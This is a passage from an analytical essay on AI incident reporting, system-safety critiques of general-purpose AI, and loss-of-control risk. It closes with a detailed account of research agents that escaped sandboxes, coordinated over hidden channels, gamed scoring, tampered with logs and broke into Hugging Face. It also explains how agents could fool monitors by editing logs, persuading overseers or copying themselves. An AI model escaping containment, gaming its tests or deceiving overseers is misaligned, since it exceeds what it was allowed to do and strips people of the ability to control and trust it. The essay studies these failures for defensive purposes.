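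In practice this duty may not yet bind anyone. In July 2026 the European Union enacted the Commission's proposed delay, which moved most rules for systems such as benefits software to 2 December 2027. The new law doesn't mention Article 73, so the duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it delays the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by the new date come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them, and those meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

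Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have less room for argument, because a separate article requires them to report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records that the Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay left the duties for these models in place.

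California's SB 53, which is also in force, covers developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the main kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
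- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law also bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks, as the National Law Review notes.

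Both regimes start late by the standard of Leveson's leading indicators. Article 73 applies only once an incident has led to harm. In California, only the deception category covers a near miss, so the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, which injured nobody, would have to qualify under that category. Investigators may also learn little from the Californian reports. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists their contents as the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, with no mention of causes.

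Other companies will learn little from incidents reported under California's *SB 53*. The law lets members of the public report incidents, as developers must, but it exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous, combined information once a year, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Secrecy may encourage frankness, but a yearly summary could come too late to help a developer whose model has the same flaw.

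Some companies have promised to warn each other sooner. On 9 November 2026, ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with six countries. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, and that Google and Meta did not sign.

### Safety culture at the leading laboratories

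Reporting duties depend on people inside the companies who are willing to speak up, and in 2026 several left and criticised their employers. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

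In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and outsiders can't tell how many colleagues agree with them. The companies have an obvious interest in sounding careful. Their actions are better evidence than either side's statements. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days from 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause shows that the company can stop, but not that it has decided in advance which warnings it will stop for again.

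In October METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

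If METR is right, the low risk depends on an assumption that the company's own work is steadily making less true. By Leveson's definition, each gain in the models' abilities is then a leading indicator, and the company needs to decide how it will respond to that gain before the next model is ready.

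## General-purpose models and the rules that govern them

An organization can watch for failing assumptions only if it knows what they are. A benefits office can write down the assumptions behind its fraud model because it knows what the model is for and who checks the results. The developer of a general-purpose model, one built for many tasks, can't foresee most of the ways people will use it. In his February 2025 policy brief, Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

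Dobbe published the brief about a week after the first *International AI Safety Report* came out (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). Governments had asked for that report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and 96 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Dobbe welcomed the report's mention of system safety but objected to two entries in its glossary.

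One entry defined a "system" as AI models combined with other components, "such as user interfaces or content filters", to make an application. Dobbe calls this "too narrow to properly understand how unsafe system behaviors emerge", because it leaves out users and everything else that isn't technical. An engineer who uses this definition will think of adding a filter, but not of training staff, changing a procedure or banning a use.

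The other entry defined safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", which in Dobbe's view "does not embrace the sociotechnical system nature of safety". He thinks the examples that follow leave room for a sociotechnical view, because they include costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, and nobody can tell from an output alone whether the setting is high-stakes.

### The argument step by step

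Dobbe's reasoning runs through several sections of the brief. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. A claim that software is safe means nothing without a context of use.
2. Developers build general-purpose models without one and hope that others will turn them into products.
3. Software lets developers add complexity until nobody can specify or understand what they have built.
4. Filters and extra training added afterwards can make outputs more reliable, but they lack a context too, so they can't establish safety.
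5. "Safe general-purpose AI" is therefore a contradiction, and many safety-critical settings should use simpler systems.

The third step is what Leveson calls the *curse of flexibility*. Steel and concrete limit how many floors an engineer can add to a building, but programmers can keep adding features without reaching a physical limit, so the limit becomes how much people can understand. When something goes wrong, competition and cost encourage developers to add another layer of software rather than redesign the system. Leveson thinks the most serious problems arise when "nobody understands what the software should do", or what it should not do.

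Dobbe considers generative AI the epitome of this curse. Even a few choices by the organisation using a model produce more versions than anyone can test. Ten yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the model can search the web, remember earlier conversations or send emails, give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 configurations, not counting differences among users.

### Does safety need a context?

Engineers who specialise in assurance, meaning justified confidence in a system, largely accept the first step. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, limits its main claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) likewise treats safety as largely meaningful only for a whole system, but adds that engineers can measure properties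 of a component that are relevant to safety. Testing a model without a context can therefore provide useful evidence, though it can't establish whether the whole system is safe.

This step applies to every component, including Leveson's automatic door, so it can't by itself show that general-purpose models are worse than narrow ones. Once a hospital gives a model one job, the model has a context. The word "oxymoron" fits a developer's claim that a model is safe when no use is named, but that doesn't make every system containing the model unsafe. Dobbe is more cautious in his text than in his heading. When he asks whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers, "In some ways, yes."

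A general-purpose model keeps its other abilities even when it is given only one job. A hospital might use one only to answer questions about visiting hours, but a parent could still ask it about a child's medication and get an answer. A program that can only look up visiting hours doesn't have this hazard.

### Constraints that hold across uses

A developer can set some constraints without knowing how its model will be used. Hardly anyone needs instructions for making a nerve agent, so a developer can tell its model to refuse everyone. But some developers make exceptions even for dangerous abilities. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that vet users and give access only to those they trust, which makes the constraint depend on context again, in this case on who the user is.

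Most constraints depend heavily on context. A nurse may need to know what dose of a painkiller is fatal, but a suicidal teenager must not get the same answer. A hospital can tell them apart because its nurses log in. The developer of a general-purpose model often has only the question to go on, so any fixed rule for answering it will fail one of them.

Developers struggle to make models follow even the rules they have chosen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update* that it remains difficult to specify behaviour precisely enough for models to show it reliably across the range of real uses. A change made for one purpose can also undo a developer's work. In an example from the 2026 report, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe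 medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a company repeating those benchmarks would not have noticed the increase in errors.

Developers can also miss problems in their own products. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

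The Singapore document's companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including that people should be able to interrupt an agent and that it should have only the access its task requires. A developer can still build a stop command and a permission system without knowing the task, but someone who does know it has to decide which permissions to grant and whether stopping halfway is safe.

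### Analysing a model from the outside

The organisation that uses a model, which regulators call the deployer, knows the context but usually can't inspect the model. It can still do much of an STPA. For example, a hospital's analyst can list the commands a model gives and ask what happens if one is wrong, late or missing, without knowing how the model works internally.

The analyst will have more trouble with the loss scenarios, which must explain why the model might give a wrong command. Developers know what data they used and which safety problems came up during development, but they keep much of this to themselves. Disclosure would help only partly because, according to the 2026 report, even researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

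In other industries, suppliers pass on safety arguments along with their parts. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes the same for AI. Each supplier would write a structured argument, backed by evidence, about its own component, and the manufacturer would use these to build an argument for the whole product.

For this to work, the supplier has to promise something definite. Electricity is also a general-purpose product. The supplier doesn't know whether a customer will plug in a toaster or a ventilator, but it promises to keep the voltage within a certain range, and appliance makers can design for that range. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A deployer therefore has to assume that the model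 might produce any output, and limit what each output can do. This is feasible if the model drafts letters for an official to sign, but much harder if it has replaced the official.

### Do simpler tools do as well?

Dobbe recommends lower-complexity models for many critical settings because engineers can analyse and redesign the systems around them more easily. He cites no study comparing simple and general-purpose tools on the same job, and single-purpose tools have sometimes failed. A sepsis alarm missed two-thirds of cases in American hospitals, and another algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their illness.

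But the second case also supports Dobbe. Once researchers found the fault, changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the bias. A general-purpose model has no single target to change this way.

A less accurate tool can be safer if people notice its mistakes more easily. Suppose a simple program makes mistakes in 20 of every 1,000 benefits letters, and officials catch 18 of them because the mistakes look odd, so two bad letters go out. A general-purpose model makes mistakes in only 10, but it writes so fluently that officials catch just 7, so three bad letters go out. The model would be safer only if officials caught more than 80 percent of its mistakes. These numbers are invented, and an office would have to measure its own before choosing.

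There may be no simple tool for open-ended work, such as answering letters in forty languages. An office can sometimes use the general-purpose model to help design a system and leave it out of daily operation. It could ask the model to write a short program that applies the benefit rules, have engineers check the program line by line, and then run only that program. The office would get some of the model's ability without having to control the model in use.

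### What scaling has changed

Dobbe also attacked the "blind belief" that larger models are better. He cited researchers who consider that assumption fundamentally flawed, and pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models seemed to match leading ones while using much less computing power.

This view has held up poorly as a claim about ability. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that using more computing power for initial training was still improving models. AI systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer models have since far exceeded that. According to the Singapore Consensus, by July 2026 new models had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than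 1,000 percent.

Dobbe was partly right that design matters as well as size. A growing share of the gains came from training after the initial stage and from letting models work longer on an answer. But working longer also takes more computing power, so these gains aren't evidence against scaling in the wider sense.

The argument about specification still holds for more capable models, because they have more uses and so more contexts in which someone has to work out what they must not do. Testing has become harder too. The 2026 report warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Dobbe's concerns about energy use also remain.

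His advice to prefer simpler systems now has a greater downside. If a general-purpose model detects sepsis in infants whom a simple model misses, refusing to use it also leads to deaths. A hospital then has to compare the harm from each choice rather than assume the simpler system is the cautious one.

### How the official reports responded

Two official documents from 2026, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, cover system safety, but neither adopts Dobbe's definition of a system. Dobbe's co-author Shalaleh Rismani was a core writer of the report, which Dobbe reviewed informally. The Singapore Consensus came out of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, companies and officials.

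| What Dobbe asked for | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Singapore Consensus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A system that includes people and institutions | Still models plus other components, "such as a chat interface" | Repeats the 2025 definition word for word |
| Safety as more than harmless outputs | "Unlikely to cause harm", through misuse or malfunction | No definition in its glossary |
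| Hazard analysis of the whole system | Lists system safety analysis, including STPA, among 14 methods | Less than a page, which notes that such audits are "not common" |
| Technical and social measures designed together | Covers both, mostly in separate sections | Leaves policy research out of its scope |

The new definition of safety refers to harm instead of harmful outputs, so it now covers an output that looks harmless but leads to a death. The definition of a hazard changed less. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, the broad usage that Leveson rejects.

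Dobbe thinks engineers should start from the whole system and derive requirements for the model from it. Listing STPA as one of 14 methods, alongside benchmarks and risk matrices, also falls short of this because a company can skip it.

The short Singapore section goes further by attributing most safety failures partly to how organisations identify and respond to risks, as well as to flaws in a system's design. But it describes system safety assessment as checking whether a system "continues to function as intended" when people make mistakes or parts fail, which Leveson would call reliability rather than safety.

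The 2026 International AI Safety Report added hazard analysis, but it also moved away from Dobbe's work by dropping many of the harms he studies. The first edition covered bias, privacy and environmental damage. The second concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and leaves those subjects to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

Some developers now use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bengio and colleagues noted in the November 2025 update that experts dispute whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. Dobbe's argument explains part of the difficulty, since a developer must state a use before arguing that the model is safe for it.

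### Who answers for what in the EU

The EU's AI Act borrows from product safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a toy must show that the product meets certain requirements before selling it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, which depend mainly on what the AI is for. Software that sorts job applications is high-risk, for example. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to classify, so lawmakers gave its maker separate duties.

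| | Example | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | A company that trains a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. For the most capable models, also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| System provider | A company that turns the model into benefits software | Manage the risks of the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and design for human oversight | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
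| Deployer | The benefits office | Follow the instructions, appoint overseers and monitor the system. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights | Applies from December 2027 |

If a benefits office starts using an ordinary chatbot to decide who gets benefits, the Act can reclassify the office as the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The rule ensures that someone is responsible for the new use, but it may leave an office with little technical expertise responsible for a model that its own maker can't fully explain.

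The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how model makers can meet their duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. During drafting, Dobbe objected that the experts had assigned technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups, although safety depends on how the two interact. The finished Code does cover how companies allocate responsibility for risks internally, but it applies only to model makers and not to organizations that use the models, such as hospitals or benefits offices.

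Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euronews described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

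*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what model makers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

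### What a system safety reading finds missing

Dobbe predicted that product safety standards would "never be sufficient", because they concentrate on technical measures and safety depends on the context. He also worried that technology companies dominated the bodies writing the standards. His criticism is too broad if applied to the whole Act, which also requires human oversight and places duties on deployers. The requirement closest to a hazard analysis is the fundamental rights assessment, in which the deployer must consider whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what to do if harm occurs. The Commission published a draft form for the assessment in November 2026.

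The timetable is harder to defend from a system safety point of view. From August 2026 to December 2027, the Commission can enforce the duties attached to models while most duties attached to high-risk uses don't yet apply, whereas Dobbe wanted engineers to start from the use and work back to the model. Other laws protect people in the meantime. A Dutch court, for example, stopped SyRI on human rights grounds without an AI Act. National authorities, which will enforce much of the law on high-risk systems, may need the extra time. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their official contact points, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

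Information also has to travel from users back to model makers and regulators. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened a channel for companies that build on a model to complain about its maker's documentation, copyright policy or security. Anyone, including a caseworker, can also report a suspected breach of the rules the AI Office enforces. But a mistake that a model repeats every week may not breach any rule, and a caseworker who wants it fixed may still have to rely on the benefits office and the software company to pass the problem on.

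Some harmful uses may get no analysis of their own. The Singapore Consensus reports that language models have played a part in suicides among vulnerable people. A private conversation with a general chatbot isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so perhaps no system provider or deployer has a duty to analyse its hazards. The model maker might have to consider these hazards as a large-scale risk, but a danger to a few people in each town can be hard to recognise as one.

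The Act also doesn't make anyone responsible for everything that depends on the same model. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a benefits office all use one model, and an update makes it worse at reading dates. Even if each has planned for its own system to fail, a family could lose an appointment, a loan and a benefit payment in the same week, and find that every office it turns to for help is dealing with the same fault. The model maker could in principle see the connection, but Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 report that developers and regulators struggle to track all the applications a model supports.

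## Loss of control and catastrophic risk from advanced AI

Loss of control is the fear that people will one day be unable to correct or stop an AI system. By contrast, if an update makes a model misread dates, the people who depend on it can go back to the old version. Steve Barrett and colleagues quote two official definitions in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The EU's Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The first International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that escaped its restrictions for a week before its developer stopped it might meet the first definition but not the second.

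Researchers who use system safety disagree about whether to apply it to such agents at all.

### The dispute over speculative risk

Dobbe warns of "safety washing", in which a company gets credit for safety without making anyone safer. He thinks attention to a hypothetical superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) draws effort away from hazards in systems that people already use. Kroll and colleagues take a similar view. They describe the community concerned with existential risk as organised, influential and linked to the effective altruism and transhumanist movements, and they quote other researchers who found that it had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". They also object to the assumption that AI is so alien that engineers must reinvent safety.

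An engineer could accept this last objection and reach the opposite conclusion. If AI isn't fundamentally different from earlier technologies, safety methods developed for missiles and reactors should also help with powerful AI agents, including those still in development.

The claim about effort is hard to check because it depends on what people would otherwise do. A researcher who gave up studying runaway agents might turn to welfare algorithms, but might also take a job making models faster. A better argument for concentrating on existing systems is that they provide evidence. Someone analysing a benefits office can watch officials at work and discover that a diagram of the control structure is wrong, whereas few facts could contradict a diagram of an agent that doesn't exist.

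This argument weakens as such agents are built. When Dobbe published his chapter in 2022, an AI breaking out of its test environment to attack another company was hypothetical, but in July 2026 one did so.

### What the analyses produced

In a December 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues follow STAMP in counting any breach of a safety constraint as a loss of control. The loss can happen suddenly or build up over years. It can be active, when an AI undermines its overseers, or passive, when people stop overseeing the AI properly. A small example of passive loss is an official approving whatever a fraud model flags.

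They then go through each part of a simple control loop and ask how the characteristics of AI could make it fail. They cover how the controller chooses commands, its process model, the controlled process, the means of carrying out commands, the sensors and the delays. This produces a set of prompts for people responsible for a particular system. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

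Their loop is deliberately simple. They have not fully covered systems with several AI agents, AI that improves itself or changes its own training, systems without a single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. They also set aside alignment and the question of whether anyone should train more capable models. They call it an open question whether the framework would work for AI that matches or exceeds people's general abilities.

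These exclusions cover most of the scenarios that people worried about catastrophe have in mind, leaving a checklist that an operator could use today.

The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control* goes further up the hierarchy by treating society as a controller too. It examines whether each controller can sense, understand, decide and act. Its author modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, using one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point.

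| Controller | Ability | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Company running an agent | Sensing | Someone falsifies the logs, or the agent runs a copy of itself where nobody is monitoring |
| Regulator | Understanding and deciding | It has too few analysts, or industry lobbyists capture it |
| The public | Acting | People lose the economic or political power to apply pressure |

One failure can lead to the next. If AI takes over much of AI research, fewer people will work in the laboratories, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers and less internal criticism. Bad decisions, including decisions to automate further, could then get through more easily. The essayist therefore sees loss of control as a series of breaches, which might include a court ruling or a law that failed to pass. AI could also strengthen oversight, for example by helping investigators trace which system did what, or by protecting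 people from manipulation.

The concept of a controller applies only loosely at this level, because members of the public disagree about which states are safe and get their information from different places, whereas a thermostat has one target and one reading. The essayist acknowledges leaving out a huge amount of detail. The exercise still helps in deciding where to look, since an analyst who studied only the model wouldn't think to count the people left in the research department.

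Mylius examined how AI companies identify hazards. In 2025 their published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but he found no detailed description of a systematic method. A company may do more than it publishes. But he argues that without a systematic method, it can't be very confident that its safety arguments cover every significant risk. He tried STPA on an imagined research agent that might leak its developer's secrets, and found technical causes as well as organisational ones, such as a delayed shutdown.

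He expects companies to object that STPA is slow, expensive, subjective and unfamiliar to their staff. He doesn't claim that only STPA could find these causes, and he recommends trying it on a real system with information from its developers. One or two people would analyse a single threat, record how long it took and compare their findings with the hazards the company already knew about. The cost would be trivial for a company that spends billions on training models.

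### When the controlled process can defeat its controller

All of these analyses face the objection, stated in the essay on Leveson, that AI can "act back" on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it. A boiler can break down, but it doesn't alter the thermometer to stay on. In the notation of the control loop, a capable agent could edit logs to change what its overseers observe (*y*), use persuasion to change what they believe (*m*), and copy itself to another computer so that their commands (*u*) have no effect. With enough political influence, AI could also change which states people count as safe (*S*).

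An agent's ability to search for gaps in monitoring undermines the usual reasoning about backups. Suppose there are 10,000 ways for an agent to do something forbidden, and each of two monitors misses 100 of them. If their blind spots are unrelated, both will miss about one of the 10,000. A random fault would take that route once in 10,000 times, but an agent that could search for it might use it every time.

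STPA's worst-case approach and its preference for removing hazards are both advantages here. For example, an agent running on a computer with no internet connection can't get online through a gap in an internet filter.

Analysts can remove only the routes to harm that they know about, and an AI agent may find one that isn't in their diagram. Safety engineers are used to machines whose parts they understand and whose complexity comes from how those parts interact. With a large model, even the developers don't fully understand the parts, and the finished system may work against the people who built it. Some critics therefore doubt that safety engineering is the right field to borrow from.

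One reply is to borrow from security engineering as well, since its practitioners expect an opponent who looks for weaknesses they missed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends isolating agents, giving them the least access they need, watching for unusual behaviour, checking inputs and outputs, and keeping logs for investigators. It also notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants. A company can therefore limit the damage without first settling whether its agent is hostile. Security engineering is also compatible with system safety because, as Barrett and colleagues note, STAMP applies to security losses as well as accidents.

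Intruders still break into companies with strong security engineering. These companies usually recover because the damage is limited, but relying on recovery is a poor plan for advanced AI if a single system's escape could be irreversible.

Long (2026) raises a different difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, which draws on doctoral work among safety assurance researchers at the University of York. Engineers who want to show that a system is safe first draw its boundary. If they draw it too narrowly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if too widely, they have to answer for things they can't affect. They then limit their argument to certain operating conditions and usually to intended use, and they need a definition of harm. Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations,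 the theoretical study of what agents and goals are.

To illustrate, imagine an agent whose developer asks it to get a high score on a test:

- **Boundary:** If the agent can break into other companies' computers, it is unclear whether the analysis should include them.
- **Intended use:** If it attacks one of those companies to raise its score, nobody has misused it, but nobody intended the attack either.
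- **Harm:** If it talks its supervisor into approving a risky step, someone has to decide whether it informed the supervisor or manipulated him.

Long's argument is more damaging to a claim that an agent is safe than to a search for ways it could be dangerous. A developer can write the constraint "no agent under test may reach the internet" and list ways it could be violated without a theory of agency, but may need something like one to show that the list is complete.

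### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in sandboxes (isolated computer environments), and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect their full ability. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, might hold solutions to their test, and broke in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody instructed them to target Hugging Face.

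The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists signs of trouble going back to May.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other in a shared software store during training | |
| 26 May | Got round a block on internet access | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alarm and advised that the test need not stop |
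| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store, which they had taken over | Shut down the store and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19–20 July | | Detected suspicious activity, linked it to the break-in and began containment |

OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, about a week after the break-in, three weeks after the June alarm and nearly eight weeks after a team had first seen agents using the message board. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion. It had announced that an autonomous agent system was responsible but didn't know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

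The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that seven percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

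The agents got past OpenAI's controls and falsified evidence, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked and rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people. This apparent motive matters for the objection about agents that defeat their overseers, because an overseer who looked only for hostility towards humans could have missed the danger.

The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week, 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces METR's text. OpenAI had the right to redact the report, though METR said that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. Commenters on the online forum LessWrong complained that the investigators had to answer a fixed list of seven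 questions and couldn't run the main model involved. The investigators also had to rely on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One AI-written summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. One commenter wanted investigators to have the access that the NTSB has after a crash.

### What the model and the organisation each explain

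Some of OpenAI's lessons are about the models themselves. The company calls reward hacking a common problem and notes that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Persistent agents had a reason to look for other routes in the test. According to one of the LessWrong commenters, METR estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way.

This explains why the agents cheated, but not why they got so many chances. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes the incident in Leveson's terms, so a reading of it as a control problem is an interpretation:

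- **Goal:** OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but staff apparently had no rule that a breach must stop the test.
- **Ability to act:** Staff could have stopped the test on 27 June.
- **Observation:** A team and two alarms picked up the activity before the break-in.
- **Model of the process:** Responders treated the July outage as a compromised software store and repaired it. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

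On this reading, the decisive failure was in the last condition, because OpenAI had the observations but they didn't reach the leaders who could have understood the danger and acted on it. If records showed that they had known about the message board in June and let the tests continue, the failure would lie in the company's goals instead. Mylius had included a delayed shutdown among his scenarios ten months earlier, which is modest evidence that analysts can anticipate such failures without hindsight.

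But the organisation's mistakes don't explain everything either. At least one agent saw the activity on the message board, called it malicious and stayed out. Another had already joined the attack but vetoed a plan to deceive people. Both had the same kind of task and the same opportunity as agents that behaved worse. An investigator who looked only at alarms and reporting lines would have no reason to ask what made these two different, although the answer might help developers train better models.

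The two kinds of cause may also have reinforced each other. OpenAI reports that the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had been trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. If using them raised an agent's scores, then because of a gap in containment, the model could have learned the behaviour that later defeated containment. Testing this would require experiments on the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated and restricted access to. If the two causes did interact in this way, a team working only on training or only on security would have missed part of the explanation.

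Kroll and colleagues could reasonably point out that much of this was ordinary. People saw warnings, the information didn't reach the right managers, and work resumed after a partial repair, as happened at NASA before the Challenger disaster. People could recognize the danger of a shared password without a theory of superintelligence.

But the incident also shows a problem with considering only deployed systems. Kroll and colleagues define an AI system as a deployed one, so their definition excludes the research model, which OpenAI never meant to deploy. People who studied loss of control had the most reason to expect agents to coordinate, look for new routes after a repair and falsify records, but even Barrett and colleagues had left systems with several agents for later work.

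### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced a slowdown on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's own safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. These measures were not enough to prevent another breach of containment, which was followed by an eleven-day pause in September.

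In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a stricter arrangement. The company moved training and evaluation to an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It is far better to find such routes in a drill than in an incident, but a drill reveals only the routes that the attacking model can find and does not conceal, and the next model may be able to find more.

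OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That speed will matter if agents can do serious harm in minutes, but it would have made little difference on 27 June, when the staff who investigated the alarm advised against stopping. The system therefore needs a trigger agreed in advance, like Google's error budget, and someone outside the research team with the authority to use it.

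### Safety cases for frontier AI

On 28 September OpenAI said that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment.

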